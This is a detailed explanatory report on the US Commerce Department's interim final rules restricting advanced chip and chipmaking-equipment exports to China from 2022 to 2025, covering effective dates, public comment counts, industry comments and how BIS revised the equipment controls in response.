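# Interim Final Rules in US Chip Export Controls, 2022 to 2025: Immediate Effect, Later Comment and Revision

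## What is an interim final rule, and which chip controls were issued as one?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). When the US government decides to require permission for exporting a certain kind of computer chip or chipmaking machine to China, BIS amends the EAR.

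An interim final rule has legal force without a prior proposal. Agencies ordinarily propose an amendment first and take comments on the draft. With an interim final rule, BIS asks for comments after issuing the rule and may revise it in response. Between October 2022 and January 2025, BIS issued its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as interim final rules.

BIS still issues chip controls as interim final rules. It announced another in November 2026, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It was published and took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting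 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What a license requirement is

BIS keeps a catalog of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not listed are classified as EAR99. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the code, the destination, and who will use the item and for what.

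A license requirement means that a company must apply to BIS and receive permission before it ships. How close this comes to a ban depends on BIS's policy for reviewing applications. In its first big chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set a presumption of denial for most applications under the new chip controls. However, it would judge applications case by case for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, the EAR's lists of close partners. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let companies ship without a license when the sale meets certain conditions.

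The controls cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules, they also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, even if those goods never enter the United States. These rules matter a great deal for chips because, as BIS noted in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), manufacturers outside the United States use American software and tools to make many of the chips in question.

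BIS can also restrict particular organizations by putting them on its Entity List, which adds license requirements for anyone dealing with them. Since October 2022, a "U.S. person" has also needed a license for certain work that supports the making of advanced chips in China, even when that person cannot tell what the chips are for. An amendment to the EAR may therefore change what a chip plant in Taiwan or an American engineer in Shanghai can lawfully do from one day to the next, so the exact date it takes effect matters.

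### Comment first, or comment later

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general US law on how agencies make rules. Under the Act's ordinary process, an agency publishes a draft, called a notice of proposed rulemaking, and accepts comments from anyone. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule, which takes effect after a delay. Until then the old regulations apply, so companies can object to the draft before it binds them.

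The first version of an interim final rule that the public sees is already law or has a fixed date on which it will become law. A chip company that wrote to BIS in late November 2022 about the October 2022 rule already had to comply with the requirements it was commenting on.

Despite the word "interim", an interim final rule is as binding as any other rule and need not have an expiry date. It stays in force until BIS amends, suspends or withdraws it, and BIS does not have to follow it with a rule labelled simply "final". Some commenters on the October 2022 rule asked BIS to consult industry in depth before releasing a final version, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS's revision of the chip controls a year later. That revision was also an interim final rule open to comment, as were the revision of the equipment controls released with it and the next four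 chip rules.

BIS can issue a rule without asking for comments. Alongside the December 2024 interim final rule, it published a final rule that added 140 organizations to the Entity List without proposing it first or requesting comments afterward.

### Why BIS may skip the proposal

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law BIS acts under, exempts BIS's export-control rules from three requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act: notice of a proposed rule, an opportunity for public participation, and a delay before the rule takes effect. BIS routinely cites this section in its rules. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a November 2026 BIS rule on a different subject, states most plainly that section 1762(a) lets the agency act "without prior notice and comment". BIS usually adds a second ground, that these rules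 involve a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, which the Administrative Procedure Act itself exempts. Because of these exemptions, BIS also does not have to prepare the analysis of a rule's burden on small businesses that the Regulatory Flexibility Act would otherwise require.

BIS therefore requests comments by choice. In its October 2023 equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS said it had set a 60-day comment period and delayed most changes by 30 days "for the purpose of gathering valuable public input". Section 1758 of ECRA also provides a separate, slower process for controlling emerging technologies, which includes notice and comment. In October 2022 BIS declined to use that process for the chipmaking equipment, citing the urgent need to counter China's actions.

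BIS gave its fullest defense of issuing rules before taking comments in October 2023, when it answered commenters, some of whom had asked for more consultation and notice. It agreed that both reduce mistakes and said it had consulted its technical advisory committees before October 2022. But it argued that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. One commenter complained that BIS had stopped asking industry for its views before publishing rules. BIS replied that the commenter was probably thinking of the Export Control Reform period, when it and the State Department generally did propose rules first, but for items that the State Department's arms regulations already controlled and that remained controlled during the comment period. BIS wrote that before that period it had issued the vast majority of its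 rules without proposing them first, but it gave no figures.

### When a rule starts to bind

Because an interim final rule can arrive without warning, BIS has several ways of softening the landing. Four terms are worth keeping apart.

- The **effective date** is the day a rule's text becomes part of the regulations.
- The **compliance date** is the later day, if BIS sets one, from which exporters must obey the new text.
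- A **savings clause** is a provision under which shipments already under way may finish their journey under the old rules by a stated deadline.
- A **temporary general license** is a published, time-limited permission that any qualifying company may use without applying.

For example, suppose BIS issues an interim final rule that newly requires a license to ship a certain accelerator card to a certain country. The effective date is March 1 and the compliance date is April 1. Under the savings clause, cards already on their way on April 1 may still be delivered until May 1. A firm in Oregon has one crate of these cards to send.

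If the crate leaves and arrives in mid-March, the firm needs no license, because the new text is in the regulations but nobody has to follow it yet. If the crate is at sea on April 1, the compliance date, the shipment is lawful only because of the savings clause. If a storm delays the ship until May 3, the firm needs a license, even though it needed none when the crate left port. If the crate is still in the Oregon warehouse on April 2, the savings clause does not cover it, because its journey has not begun.

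Suppose BIS has also issued a temporary general license, valid through December 31, for American companies that send these cards abroad only for testing before the cards go to customers elsewhere. If the firm is sending its crate for that purpose, it can ship without filing anything with BIS in advance until the license expires, but from January 1 it has to apply like other exporters.

BIS does not attach all four to every rule. The October 2022 rule had a temporary general license for roughly this sort of work, and the December 2024 rule had a compliance date of December 31 for many of its provisions. The difference between the first two terms is the easiest to miss. The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule on worldwide chip licensing, took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS did not require exporters to comply with most of it until May 15, according to *Framework for Artificial Intelligence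 Diffusion* (2025).

### The eight rules

The series begins with the October 2022 rule, in which BIS created control-list entries for advanced chips and the computers containing them, put new controls on chipmaking equipment, and restricted goods bound for supercomputers in China. BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules, widened a third to cover foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, and added the limits on what US persons may do. The equipment controls took effect on October 7, the day BIS made the rule public, and the limits on US persons on October 12. The chip and supercomputer controls and the foreign direct product rules followed on October 21.

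Three months later BIS extended the same controls to Macau, a Special Administrative Region of China. The EAR treat Macau as a destination separate from China, and BIS did not change that. The agency was concerned that chips sold to Macau would be diverted to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued in January 2023, also cites the large sums China had invested in a special economic zone to develop semiconductors in Macau. The amendment mostly inserts "or Macau" wherever the 2022 text had named China: in seven control-list entries, the two new foreign direct product rules, the controls on end uses and on US persons, and the temporary general license.

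This short rule is a good example of an interim final rule. It took effect on January 17, 2023, a day before it was published. Its own savings clause gave exporters until February 16 to export goods that were on the dock, aboard a carrier or on the way to a port on January 17. The comment period on the October 2022 rule ran until January 31, so BIS amended the controls before it had all the comments on them. The agency attributed the change to its own review and to questions it had received since October, and promised a later rule that would respond to the comments.

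That answer came in October 2023, in two rules. In the chip rule, BIS rewrote the technical definition of an advanced chip and extended the license requirement from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries, to make evasion through third countries harder. In the equipment rule, it added more types of machine and moved the 2022 equipment controls into older entries on the control list. It also formally defined an "advanced-node integrated circuit", roughly as a chip made with a process past thresholds set in the EAR.

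The two texts contained mistakes, which BIS corrected in April 2024 through another interim final rule. Some were trivial, such as ten control-list entries that referred to a "Note 4" BIS had deleted during drafting. At least one was serious. As BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), certain powerful computers had long needed a license for every country except Canada. The October 2023 text moved those containing an advanced chip into new paragraphs, where the requirement covered fewer countries. As a result, these more sensitive computers became easier to export to many destinations than the others. BIS restored the old requirement. Public comments on a draft might have caught this unintended loosening.

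BIS issued the last three rules within seven weeks, at the end of the Biden administration. The December 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, and on more types of chipmaking equipment. It also created new foreign direct product rules that extended license requirements to more foreign-made equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest, extending the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. It also introduced the first controls on the model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) of certain closed AI models. BIS has since formally rescinded that rule, as Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

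Days after the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published the Foundry rule, which concerns factories that make chips to other companies' designs and firms that package and test them. BIS had found that a customer could misstate how powerful a chip was, and that the factory often had no good way to check. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), therefore bases its checks on things a factory or packager can verify, such as the number of transistors. Certain advanced chips count as controlled unless one of three listed grounds for an exception applies.

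In the table, "Made public" is the day BIS released the text or put it on display at the Office of the Federal Register. "Published" is the day it appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette. The citation gives the volume and page, so 87 FR 62186 is page 62186 of volume 87.

| Rule | Made public | Published | Citation | First effective date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
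| October 2022 rule | October 7, 2022 | October 13, 2022 | 87 FR 62186 | October 7, 2022 | First controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China |
| Macau extension | By January 18, 2023 | January 18, 2023 | 88 FR 2821 | January 17, 2023 | Same controls for Macau |
| October 2023 chip rule | October 17, 2023 | October 25, 2023 | 88 FR 73458 | November 17, 2023 | New definition of controlled chips; more countries |
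| October 2023 equipment rule | October 17, 2023 | October 25, 2023 | 88 FR 73424 | November 17, 2023 | Revised and added controls on chipmaking equipment |
| April 2024 corrections | March 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 89 FR 23876 | April 4, 2024 | Corrections to both October 2023 rules |
| December 2024 rule | December 2, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 89 FR 96790 | December 2, 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, new foreign direct product rules |
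| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | January 15, 2025 | 90 FR 4544 | January 13, 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips; some model weights |
| Foundry rule | January 15, 2025 | January 16, 2025 | 90 FR 5298 | January 16, 2025 | Due diligence for chip fabricators and packagers |

Three of these rules took effect on the day BIS made them public, before the *Federal Register* printed them: the October 2022 rule, the December 2024 rule and the AI Diffusion Rule. The equipment controls in the October 2022 rule took effect six days before the rule appeared in print.

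The October 2023 pair, by contrast, was released on October 17, as BIS confirmed in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* (2024), but most of the changes took effect on November 17. The release date is often given as the date the United States tightened its chip controls, though the old controls still governed exports for about another month. BIS described the delay as 30 days, which is correct counting from October 18, when the Office of the Federal Register filed both texts, but only 23 days passed between publication and the effective date. One amendment in the equipment rule had a much later effective date, January 1, 2026.

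Official sources give different dates for the AI Diffusion Rule. In a notice about a public briefing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) dated the rule's first public display to January 10, 2025, but in the Foundry rule it gave January 13. The White House also announced the release on January 13, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the table uses that date. The sources also differ on when the rule took effect. On its web page *Advanced Compute Resources*, BIS described the rule as effective on publication, which would mean January 15. But BIS had posted that page in advance and warned readers that the *Federal Register* version controls, and that version gives an effective date of January 13.

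## How many comments arrived, and who sent them?

BIS counted 43 comments on the October 2022 rule, while the *Federal Register*'s website shows 49. Both counts can be right, since BIS included only the comments it considered responsive.

In its October 2023 equipment rule, BIS reported "43 responsive public comments" on the October 2022 rule but didn't explain what would make a comment unresponsive. The larger number comes from the October 2022 rule's online record, which takes its count from Regulations.gov, the portal where people file comments. The records for other BIS rules show 41 comments on the October 2023 chip rule, 23 on the October 2023 equipment rule, 13 on the December 2024 rule, 15 on the January 2025 Foundry rule and 67 on the AI Diffusion Rule. No count was found for the Macau extension or the April 2024 corrections.

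| Rule | Comments due | Extended to | Comments on record | Count last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | December 12, 2022 | January 31, 2023 | 49 | February 27, 2023 |
| October 2023 chip rule | December 18, 2023 | January 17, 2024 | 41 | February 17, 2024 |
| October 2023 equipment rule | December 18, 2023 | January 17, 2024 | 23 | January 31, 2024 |
| April 2024 corrections | April 29, 2024 | – | Not found | – |
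| December 2024 rule | January 31, 2025 | March 14, 2025 | 13 | March 15, 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | May 15, 2025 | – | 67 | May 16, 2025 |
| Foundry rule | March 14, 2025 | – | 15 | March 15, 2025 |

The record for the AI Diffusion Rule gives May 16 as the end of the comment period. The table uses May 15 because, for the other five rules with a record, the recorded end date is one day after the actual deadline.

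### Why the counts are rough

BIS did not explain the gap of six between its figure and the website's. Off-topic letters, duplicates or confidential filings may account for it. BIS tells anyone whose comment contains business secrets to submit two versions, one with a file name beginning "BC" for the agency and one beginning "P" for the public. It is unclear whether the website counts such a pair once or twice. According to the website, agencies may also withhold all or part of a submission, and a comment may stay unreadable until the agency approves it, so a hand count of the docket might give a third number.

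The counts for the last three rules may be too low. The website last updated them the day after comments closed, whereas it updated the October 2022 count almost four weeks after the close. Large commenters often file at the last moment. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body for US chip companies, dated its comment on the Foundry rule March 14, the day of the deadline (*SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR*, 2025). If BIS needed a few days to process the last comments, then 13, 15 and 67 are all undercounts. The difference between 49 and 13 therefore doesn't establish that interest in the controls fell by three quarters.

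Some rules also share a docket, or online file. BIS put the October 2023 chip rule in the same docket as the October 2022 rule. It directed comments on the April 2024 corrections to the equipment rule's docket, although the corrections also covered the chip rule. The equipment rule's count of 23 comments dates from January 2024, so it cannot include any comments on the corrections. The notice that extended the deadline for the two October 2023 rules has a separate count of 14, and the website does not show whether those 14 are among the 23. The Foundry rule also amended the December 2024 rule, and BIS asked for comments on those amendments in the Foundry docket, so some of the 15 comments there may be about the December rule.

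Some senders also filed more than one comment. On January 17, 2024, SIA filed *SIA Comments on AC/S IFR* (2024) on the chip rule and *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) on the equipment rule. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, addressed both rules in a single letter, *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The letter is dated January 17, 2023, nine months before the rules existed, so the year is evidently a mistake for 2024.

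Each of these letters was sent on behalf of many firms. SIA says its members account for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, and the council represents over 270 companies. In a count of comments, a letter from either group is one comment, the same as a letter from a private citizen.

The six counts on the website add up to 208, but for these reasons the total does not measure how many people or organizations commented, how many firms they spoke for, or how many comments BIS had to answer.

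### The deadlines and why BIS moved them

BIS initially gave the public 60 days from publication to comment on the October 2022 rule. A week before the December 12 deadline, it filed a notice extending the comment period to January 31, 2023. According to the notice, the extension would give commenters more time to review the rule and let them benefit from BIS's ongoing outreach about it.

BIS repeated both reasons almost word for word a year later, when it moved the comment deadline for the two October 2023 rules from December 18, 2023, to January 17, 2024. The Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, went on public display on December 14, four days before the original deadline, when a careful commenter would have nearly finished.

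The extra time for outreach made a practical difference. On December 29, 2023, between the old deadline and the new one, BIS published answers to frequently asked questions about the two rules. SIA thanked BIS for those answers in its comment on the chip rule, and would have had to write without them under the original December 18 deadline. It also listed questions that remained open. Companies that must obey a rule before they comment on it are still working out what it means, and some of their questions call for an explanation more than an amendment.

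BIS used the Foundry rule to extend the comment deadline for the December 2024 rule from January 31 to March 14, 2025. It again cited its outreach, but it also wanted to give commenters time to study the Foundry rule's amendments to the December rule. BIS added that the extension did not change the December rule's effective date.

The other periods varied widely. Commenters had 120 days from publication for the AI Diffusion Rule and 25 days for the April 2024 corrections.

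### Who the commenters were

It is hard to identify commenters from BIS's replies. In the equipment rule, BIS sorted the relevant comments on the October 2022 rule into 63 topics and generally introduced each with "a commenter" or "many commenters", without giving names.

The comments' content suggests that they came from a varied group. One commenter knew enough about depositing cobalt on wafers to ask BIS to add the words "or electroless" to a control on electroplating equipment. Another asked BIS to consider what the world might lose if the rule discouraged cross-border work on health and the environment. Not everyone wanted looser rules, and one commenter called for much stricter controls, warning that Chinese chip factories might resell whole production lines to makers of military goods.

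BIS asks commenters to name their files after the person or organization submitting them, so the names appear in the dockets. Outside the dockets, the easiest letters to find are from trade associations, because SIA and the US-China Business Council post theirs on their websites. Those letters are little evidence of the overall mix of commenters, since anyone may file, including individual chipmakers and equipment makers, foreign governments, researchers and private citizens.

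### What the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for

SIA commented at least five times between January 2023 and March 2025. Its members had a lot of revenue at stake in China, which by SIA's own figures accounted for 36% of US chip revenue in 2021. SIA accepted that national security requires some targeted controls, and its requests mostly concerned how BIS should write and apply them.

The first filing, *SIA Comments on Interim Final Rule* (2023), is dated January 13, 2023. SIA first objected to the rules' complexity, counting nine kinds of foreign direct product rule in the EAR. To apply most of them, a company has to find out whether the foreign equipment that made a product was derived from certain American technology, and that equipment may be years old. SIA argued that many foreign firms would avoid this work by buying from non-American suppliers, even where the rules did not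 apply to them. The industry calls this "designing out" American products.

For the same reason, SIA asked BIS to persuade allied governments to adopt similar controls. The foreign direct product rules give foreign manufacturers a reason to replace their American technology, software and tools, because doing so frees them from the rules. Over time, this leaves BIS controlling less. If the allies would not adopt similar controls, SIA wanted BIS to license exports for civilian use whenever buyers in China could get a comparable product elsewhere. BIS would then have to tell civilian from military use, and it holds that China deliberately blurs that line.

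SIA also asked BIS to go back to proposing significant rules before issuing them, and to give companies time to prepare before they have to comply. SIA understood that BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees on the October 2022 rule only on a "highly irregular and compressed timeframe".

SIA also raised a legal point about ECRA's separate process for emerging technologies, which BIS had declined to use. It recalled that in the hearings that led to ECRA, controls on chip technology for China were generally the first example given of why Congress should create that process. BIS itself had named AI chipsets in 2018 and chipmaking equipment in 2020 as technologies it was studying under that process. SIA's point is fair as to what Congress had in mind, but it does not show that BIS lacked the power to act as it did.

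Several other requests were practical:

- BIS should publish a list of the chip factories in China that the rule covers. Otherwise every exporter has to investigate for itself, and two exporters may reach opposite conclusions about the same customer.
- BIS should replace the private one-year permissions that, according to press reports, it had given to four foreign-owned factories in China. SIA preferred a public temporary general license lasting at least two years.
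- BIS should state whether its technical thresholds would stay fixed. The National Security Advisor had spoken of keeping "as large a lead as possible", but SIA could not find that policy in the regulations. If thresholds never move, ordinary laptops, phones and cars may eventually cross them.
- If BIS released licensing statistics, it should include applications still pending and those it had returned without a decision. SIA thought that an earlier release of figures on the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC had misled the public by leaving these out.

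Later in the filing, SIA asked about particular provisions. It asked, for instance, whether a "semiconductor fabrication facility" includes a separate building that makes only photomasks, the stencils used to print circuits onto chips. It also asked how far back along a supply chain the license requirement runs. A company might export a part that goes into a second product, which goes into a third, which a covered factory in China will use. SIA could not tell whether the first export needed a license, or whether the answer changed if only a small share of the final products would reach such a factory.

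By January 2024 SIA had some evidence for its warnings. Its comment on the October 2023 chip rule cited a market analysis, reported by Reuters, showing that Chinese suppliers won 47.25% of the machinery tenders held by Chinese chip foundries from January to August 2023. SIA blamed restrictions on servicing American machines already installed in China, which it said pushed even makers of older chips to switch to local equipment. The figure alone does not show how many of those tenders the suppliers won because of the controls.

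SIA also argued that extending controls too far beyond the most advanced products can help Chinese competitors. The market for the most advanced products alone is small, so a Chinese company has little reason to make the enormous investment required to compete in it. Restricting simpler products as well gives that company a much larger market without American rivals, and sales there can fund the investment.

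In this filing, SIA asked BIS to treat American companies fairly by fast-tracking comparable products from competitors whenever it licensed one company's product. It also suggested a public register of licenses by product category, since companies could otherwise learn what BIS was approving only through rumor and market research. A year earlier, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2022), a trade newsletter, had quoted SEMI, an association of companies that supply the chip industry, as warning that there was no level playing field between US companies. The quotation does not establish that SEMI filed a comment with BIS.

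Other requests were narrower. Much of the October 2023 chip rule depends on where a company is "headquartered", and SIA asked for a clear test of this. It wanted companies to be able to appeal if they notified BIS of a planned sale under a new license exception and BIS told them they needed a license. It also pointed out that some subparagraphs of one control-list entry appeared to be missing.

SIA raised the headquarters question again in *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), filed on April 29. SIA repeated comments from January that BIS had not yet addressed and asked BIS to answer them in the next round of corrections.

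SIA also objected that some of BIS's "clarifications" enlarged the controls. The law forbids companies to evade a license requirement, and SIA read "evade" to mean deceptive or otherwise illegitimate conduct. It feared that some of BIS's replies to public comments in the April 2024 rule might also cover lawful planning to avoid needing a license, such as a company openly rearranging its business in good faith. SIA asked BIS to withdraw those replies and to issue any broader definition of evasion as a proposed rule first.

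## What did the comments change in the equipment controls?

BIS responded to the equipment comments on the October 2022 rule in its October 2023 equipment rule. It dropped the control on one type of tool, exempted basic parts and materials from a license requirement aimed at China's equipment makers, and exempted Americans who work for US and allied companies. It refused to loosen several of the controls that commenters most disliked. The rule also added more machines to the controls and extended the controls to 21 more countries.

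### How BIS answered the 63 topics

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied to each of its 63 topics but published no tally of the outcomes. The tally below is this report's own, based on what BIS wrote in each reply.

| Outcome | Sorting rule | Topics | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | BIS did what the commenter wanted, even if it gave a different reason | 9, 11, 15, 19, 27, 28, 29, 31–34, 41, 43, 50, 55, 61 | 16 |
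| Partly accepted | BIS moved toward the commenter, but less far than asked or by another route, such as a temporary license | 3, 4, 8, 10, 14, 17, 20, 21, 30, 35, 36, 39, 48, 52–54 | 16 |
| Refused | The commenter objected or asked for a change, and BIS left the point as it was | 1, 2, 6, 12, 13, 16, 22–26, 37, 38, 42, 51, 56 | 16 |
| Explained | BIS said what the text meant, or that existing rules or permissions already dealt with the worry, and changed nothing | 5, 7, 18, 40, 44–47, 49, 57–60, 62, 63 | 15 |

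The even split is a coincidence, and another reader would classify a few topics differently. For instance, one commenter argued that machines for testing chips are "use" equipment, which would have kept them outside the controls on "production". BIS rejected the argument but exempted most such machines, so the topic counts as partly accepted.

The table also overstates how many separate changes BIS made. Four of the accepted topics concern EAR99 items, three concern testing and other late production steps, and two concern masks. The 16 accepted topics amount to ten changes, one of which is only a promise to seek public comment for BIS's annual report to Congress.

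### Tools that also make older chips

In October 2022, BIS created a new control-list entry, 3B090, for machines that make advanced chips. One paragraph of the entry covered machines that could deposit a cobalt film no more than 10 nanometers thick on top of the copper or cobalt wiring inside a chip.

A commenter pointed out that this paragraph of 3B090 was not limited to advanced chips. Factories had used the same machines for more than a decade to make chips with older processes, such as the 65-nanometer generation. Another paragraph of the entry already covered the cobalt tools that BIS apparently had in mind. BIS agreed, and when it abolished 3B090 and moved most of its contents into the older entries 3B001 and 3B002, it left this paragraph out, deciding "not to re-establish this control at this time". The mistaken control had been in force for a little over 13 months.

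A complaint about tungsten had a more mixed result. The old text covered machines that could fill tiny gaps with cobalt or tungsten while leaving almost no voids. The commenter thought "tungsten" was a mistake, because chipmakers had deposited it in this general way for more than two decades. BIS kept tungsten but limited the tungsten control to a selective process that fills the gap from the bottom up. For cobalt, the new paragraph no longer mentions the size of the voids, so it is broader in that respect.

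BIS also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar words in many tool descriptions. A machine may be capable of a process that its maker never intended, and BIS concluded that the old phrase could cover equipment used to make older chips.

At least one accepted comment tightened the controls rather than loosening them. The paragraph on cobalt electroplating did not cover electroless plating, which can also deposit the metal, and BIS added "electroless" at a commenter's request.

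BIS's replies to commenters do not always accurately describe what it did. BIS told one commenter that it had not adopted a suggestion to narrow a paragraph on atomic layer deposition, which builds up films a fraction of a layer at a time. But elsewhere in the same document, BIS said it had rewritten that paragraph so that it no longer covered machines that only lay down a tungsten layer without filling the whole connection, which is close to what the commenter had requested. BIS also directed the commenter to paragraph d.11 of the new entry, but its account of the changes puts the rewritten text in d.7.

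### Parts and materials for Chinese equipment makers

The most contested provision was a control on helping China build its own chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 text required a license for any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, if the exporter knew that someone in China would use it to develop or produce chipmaking equipment listed in six control-list entries. Those entries included machines for making older chips.

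Several commenters warned that US suppliers of simple goods would lose long-held positions to foreign competitors, including Chinese producers of raw materials. A supplier of EAR99 items said that fast delivery was one of its key advantages over foreign competitors, and that waiting for a license would eliminate that advantage.

In the new text, BIS narrowed the control in two ways. It now applies only to items specified on the Commerce Control List, which leaves out EAR99 goods. The equipment being built must also be "front-end" equipment, meaning machines used in the steps from blank wafer to finished wafer, before the wafer is cut into chips. BIS agreed with one group of commenters that the old provision was overbroad. It told those who had complained about EAR99 items that they had mischaracterized the rule, but it still made the change they wanted.

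A commenter had argued that the old control did not apply to EAR99 screws and tubing that a manufacturer builds into a machine. BIS replied that it did apply if the manufacturer added them while producing the machine. Since the concession took effect on November 17, 2023, a US company has been able to send such screws to a Chinese maker of etching machines without a license under this control. The company still needs a license if it knows the screws are for production machines at a Chinese factory that makes 128-layer memory chips, because a separate control on advanced chip factories covers every item subject to the EAR.

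BIS also removed masks, which are used to print circuits, from the control on making chipmaking equipment. The old text covered them because they appear in the same control-list entries as the machines. One commenter asked whether BIS had meant to include them, since they are not production equipment in the usual sense. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) had asked the same question in almost the same words. BIS agreed and excluded the entries for masks, reticles and mask blanks because they are not used to build chipmaking machines. It rejected another commenter's argument that masks are not "equipment" at all. A license requirement can still apply to items for making masks if the masks will be used to produce advanced chips.

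Several commenters wanted BIS to exempt equipment for older chips, but it did not. Instead, it issued a temporary general license for US and allied companies that rely on parts makers in China. BIS also left some doubt about who was covered by the control. In reply to a request for a clearer layout, it described the control as applying to recipients "headquartered and located" in the restricted countries. The regulation mentions only the destination, so as written it also applies to an American-owned parts plant in China.

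### Assembly, testing and packaging

After a factory prints circuits on a wafer, workers cut the wafer into chips, then package and test them. These "back-end" steps usually do not make a chip more advanced. But the October 2022 rule required a license for any item used in the "production" of chips at an advanced factory in China, and the EAR's definition of production includes assembly and testing.

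BIS dealt with part of this problem before it had the comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), dated October 28, stated that assembly, test and packaging facilities were not covered if their work did not alter the technology level. That was three weeks after the rule and more than six weeks before the original comment deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), dated January 25, repeated the answer word for word. The October 2023 rule cites only the January version, so the concession looks more recent than it was.

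The January document was mostly a reissue. Its main addition was Macau, which BIS had brought under the controls the week before. BIS again advised exporters that each building counts as a separate facility, so a company could supply a building that had only older production lines even if a neighboring building made advanced chips. If a building had both kinds of line, the whole building was restricted. In both documents BIS promised that a "final rule" would respond to the comments, but it next issued another pair of interim rules.

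The answer about back-end work addressed only separate assembly and test facilities. Testing machines inside an advanced factory still seemed to be covered, because the advice on buildings suggested that the controls applied to everything in a restricted building. A maker of test equipment objected that controlling its products by location made no sense, because they have no effect on how advanced a chip is.

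BIS agreed and wrote a broader exclusion into the regulation. For the control on advanced factories, "production" no longer includes back-end steps that leave the technology level unchanged, wherever they take place. BIS also added a matching exclusion to the limits on US persons. SIA had asked BIS to put its earlier answer into the rule and to explicitly exclude wafer probing, the testing of chips while they are still on the wafer. BIS did not mention wafer probing. It invited companies unsure whether a step counted as back-end to request an advisory opinion.

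### What counts as an advanced chip

The October 2022 rule treated a chip factory as advanced if it made any of three products: logic chips at a "technology node" of 16/14 nanometers or less, or with a non-planar transistor design; NAND memory with at least 128 layers; or DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a node of "18 nanometer half-pitch or less". BIS had not defined "technology node" or specified how to calculate half-pitch.

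One commenter explained that the term "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning. It may refer to the smallest feature a machine can print, but factories can use techniques such as double patterning to make smaller features on machines intended for larger ones. Another commenter asked BIS to publish a method for DRAM.

BIS accepted both points. For technology nodes, it adopted the "Node Range" figures in the 2016 edition of an industry document, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*. For DRAM, it took a formula from the same roadmap:

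calculated half-pitch = √(cell area ÷ cell size factor)

A cell is the area of the chip that stores one bit. The factor is 4, 6 or 8, depending on the chip's design. With a factor of 6, a cell of 1,944 square nanometers gives a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, so chips with cells of that size or smaller are advanced.

BIS moved the three thresholds into one definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits" without changing the numbers. The controls still applied to factories known to meet a threshold, but the revision made two exporters less likely to classify the same factory differently.

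### Americans at US and allied companies

The October 2022 limits on US persons applied to goods that were not otherwise subject to the EAR. A US person needed a license to ship such goods to an advanced chip factory in China, to help arrange the shipment, or to service the goods there. This applied regardless of the nationality of the factory's owner, which affected only how BIS would review the application.

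A commenter objected that the restriction on Americans affected those working at the Chinese plants of companies based in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere. Another noted that no ally had similarly restricted its own citizens. The old text therefore gave allied companies a reason to avoid employing Americans.

In response, BIS excluded individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of their employer. BIS gave the example of a freelancer, who can do this work for an allied company without a license but needs one for a company headquartered outside those countries. The exclusion does not apply to American companies. However, BIS limited two of the three remaining prohibitions to factories owned by companies headquartered in China or Macau, which helps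 American companies that supply plants owned by companies headquartered elsewhere.

BIS made two smaller changes to these limits. It allowed Americans to service the newly listed machines at factories that make only older chips. In response to a comment, it also rewrote the opening of the provision to clarify that the license requirement depends on what the person knows.

### A better chance of getting a license

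BIS also changed how it would review license applications. A commenter called the October 2022 presumption of denial one-size-fits-all, though BIS already reviewed applications for US and allied companies' plants case by case. The commenter asked BIS to consider what the item was and whether a factory could use it directly in advanced production.

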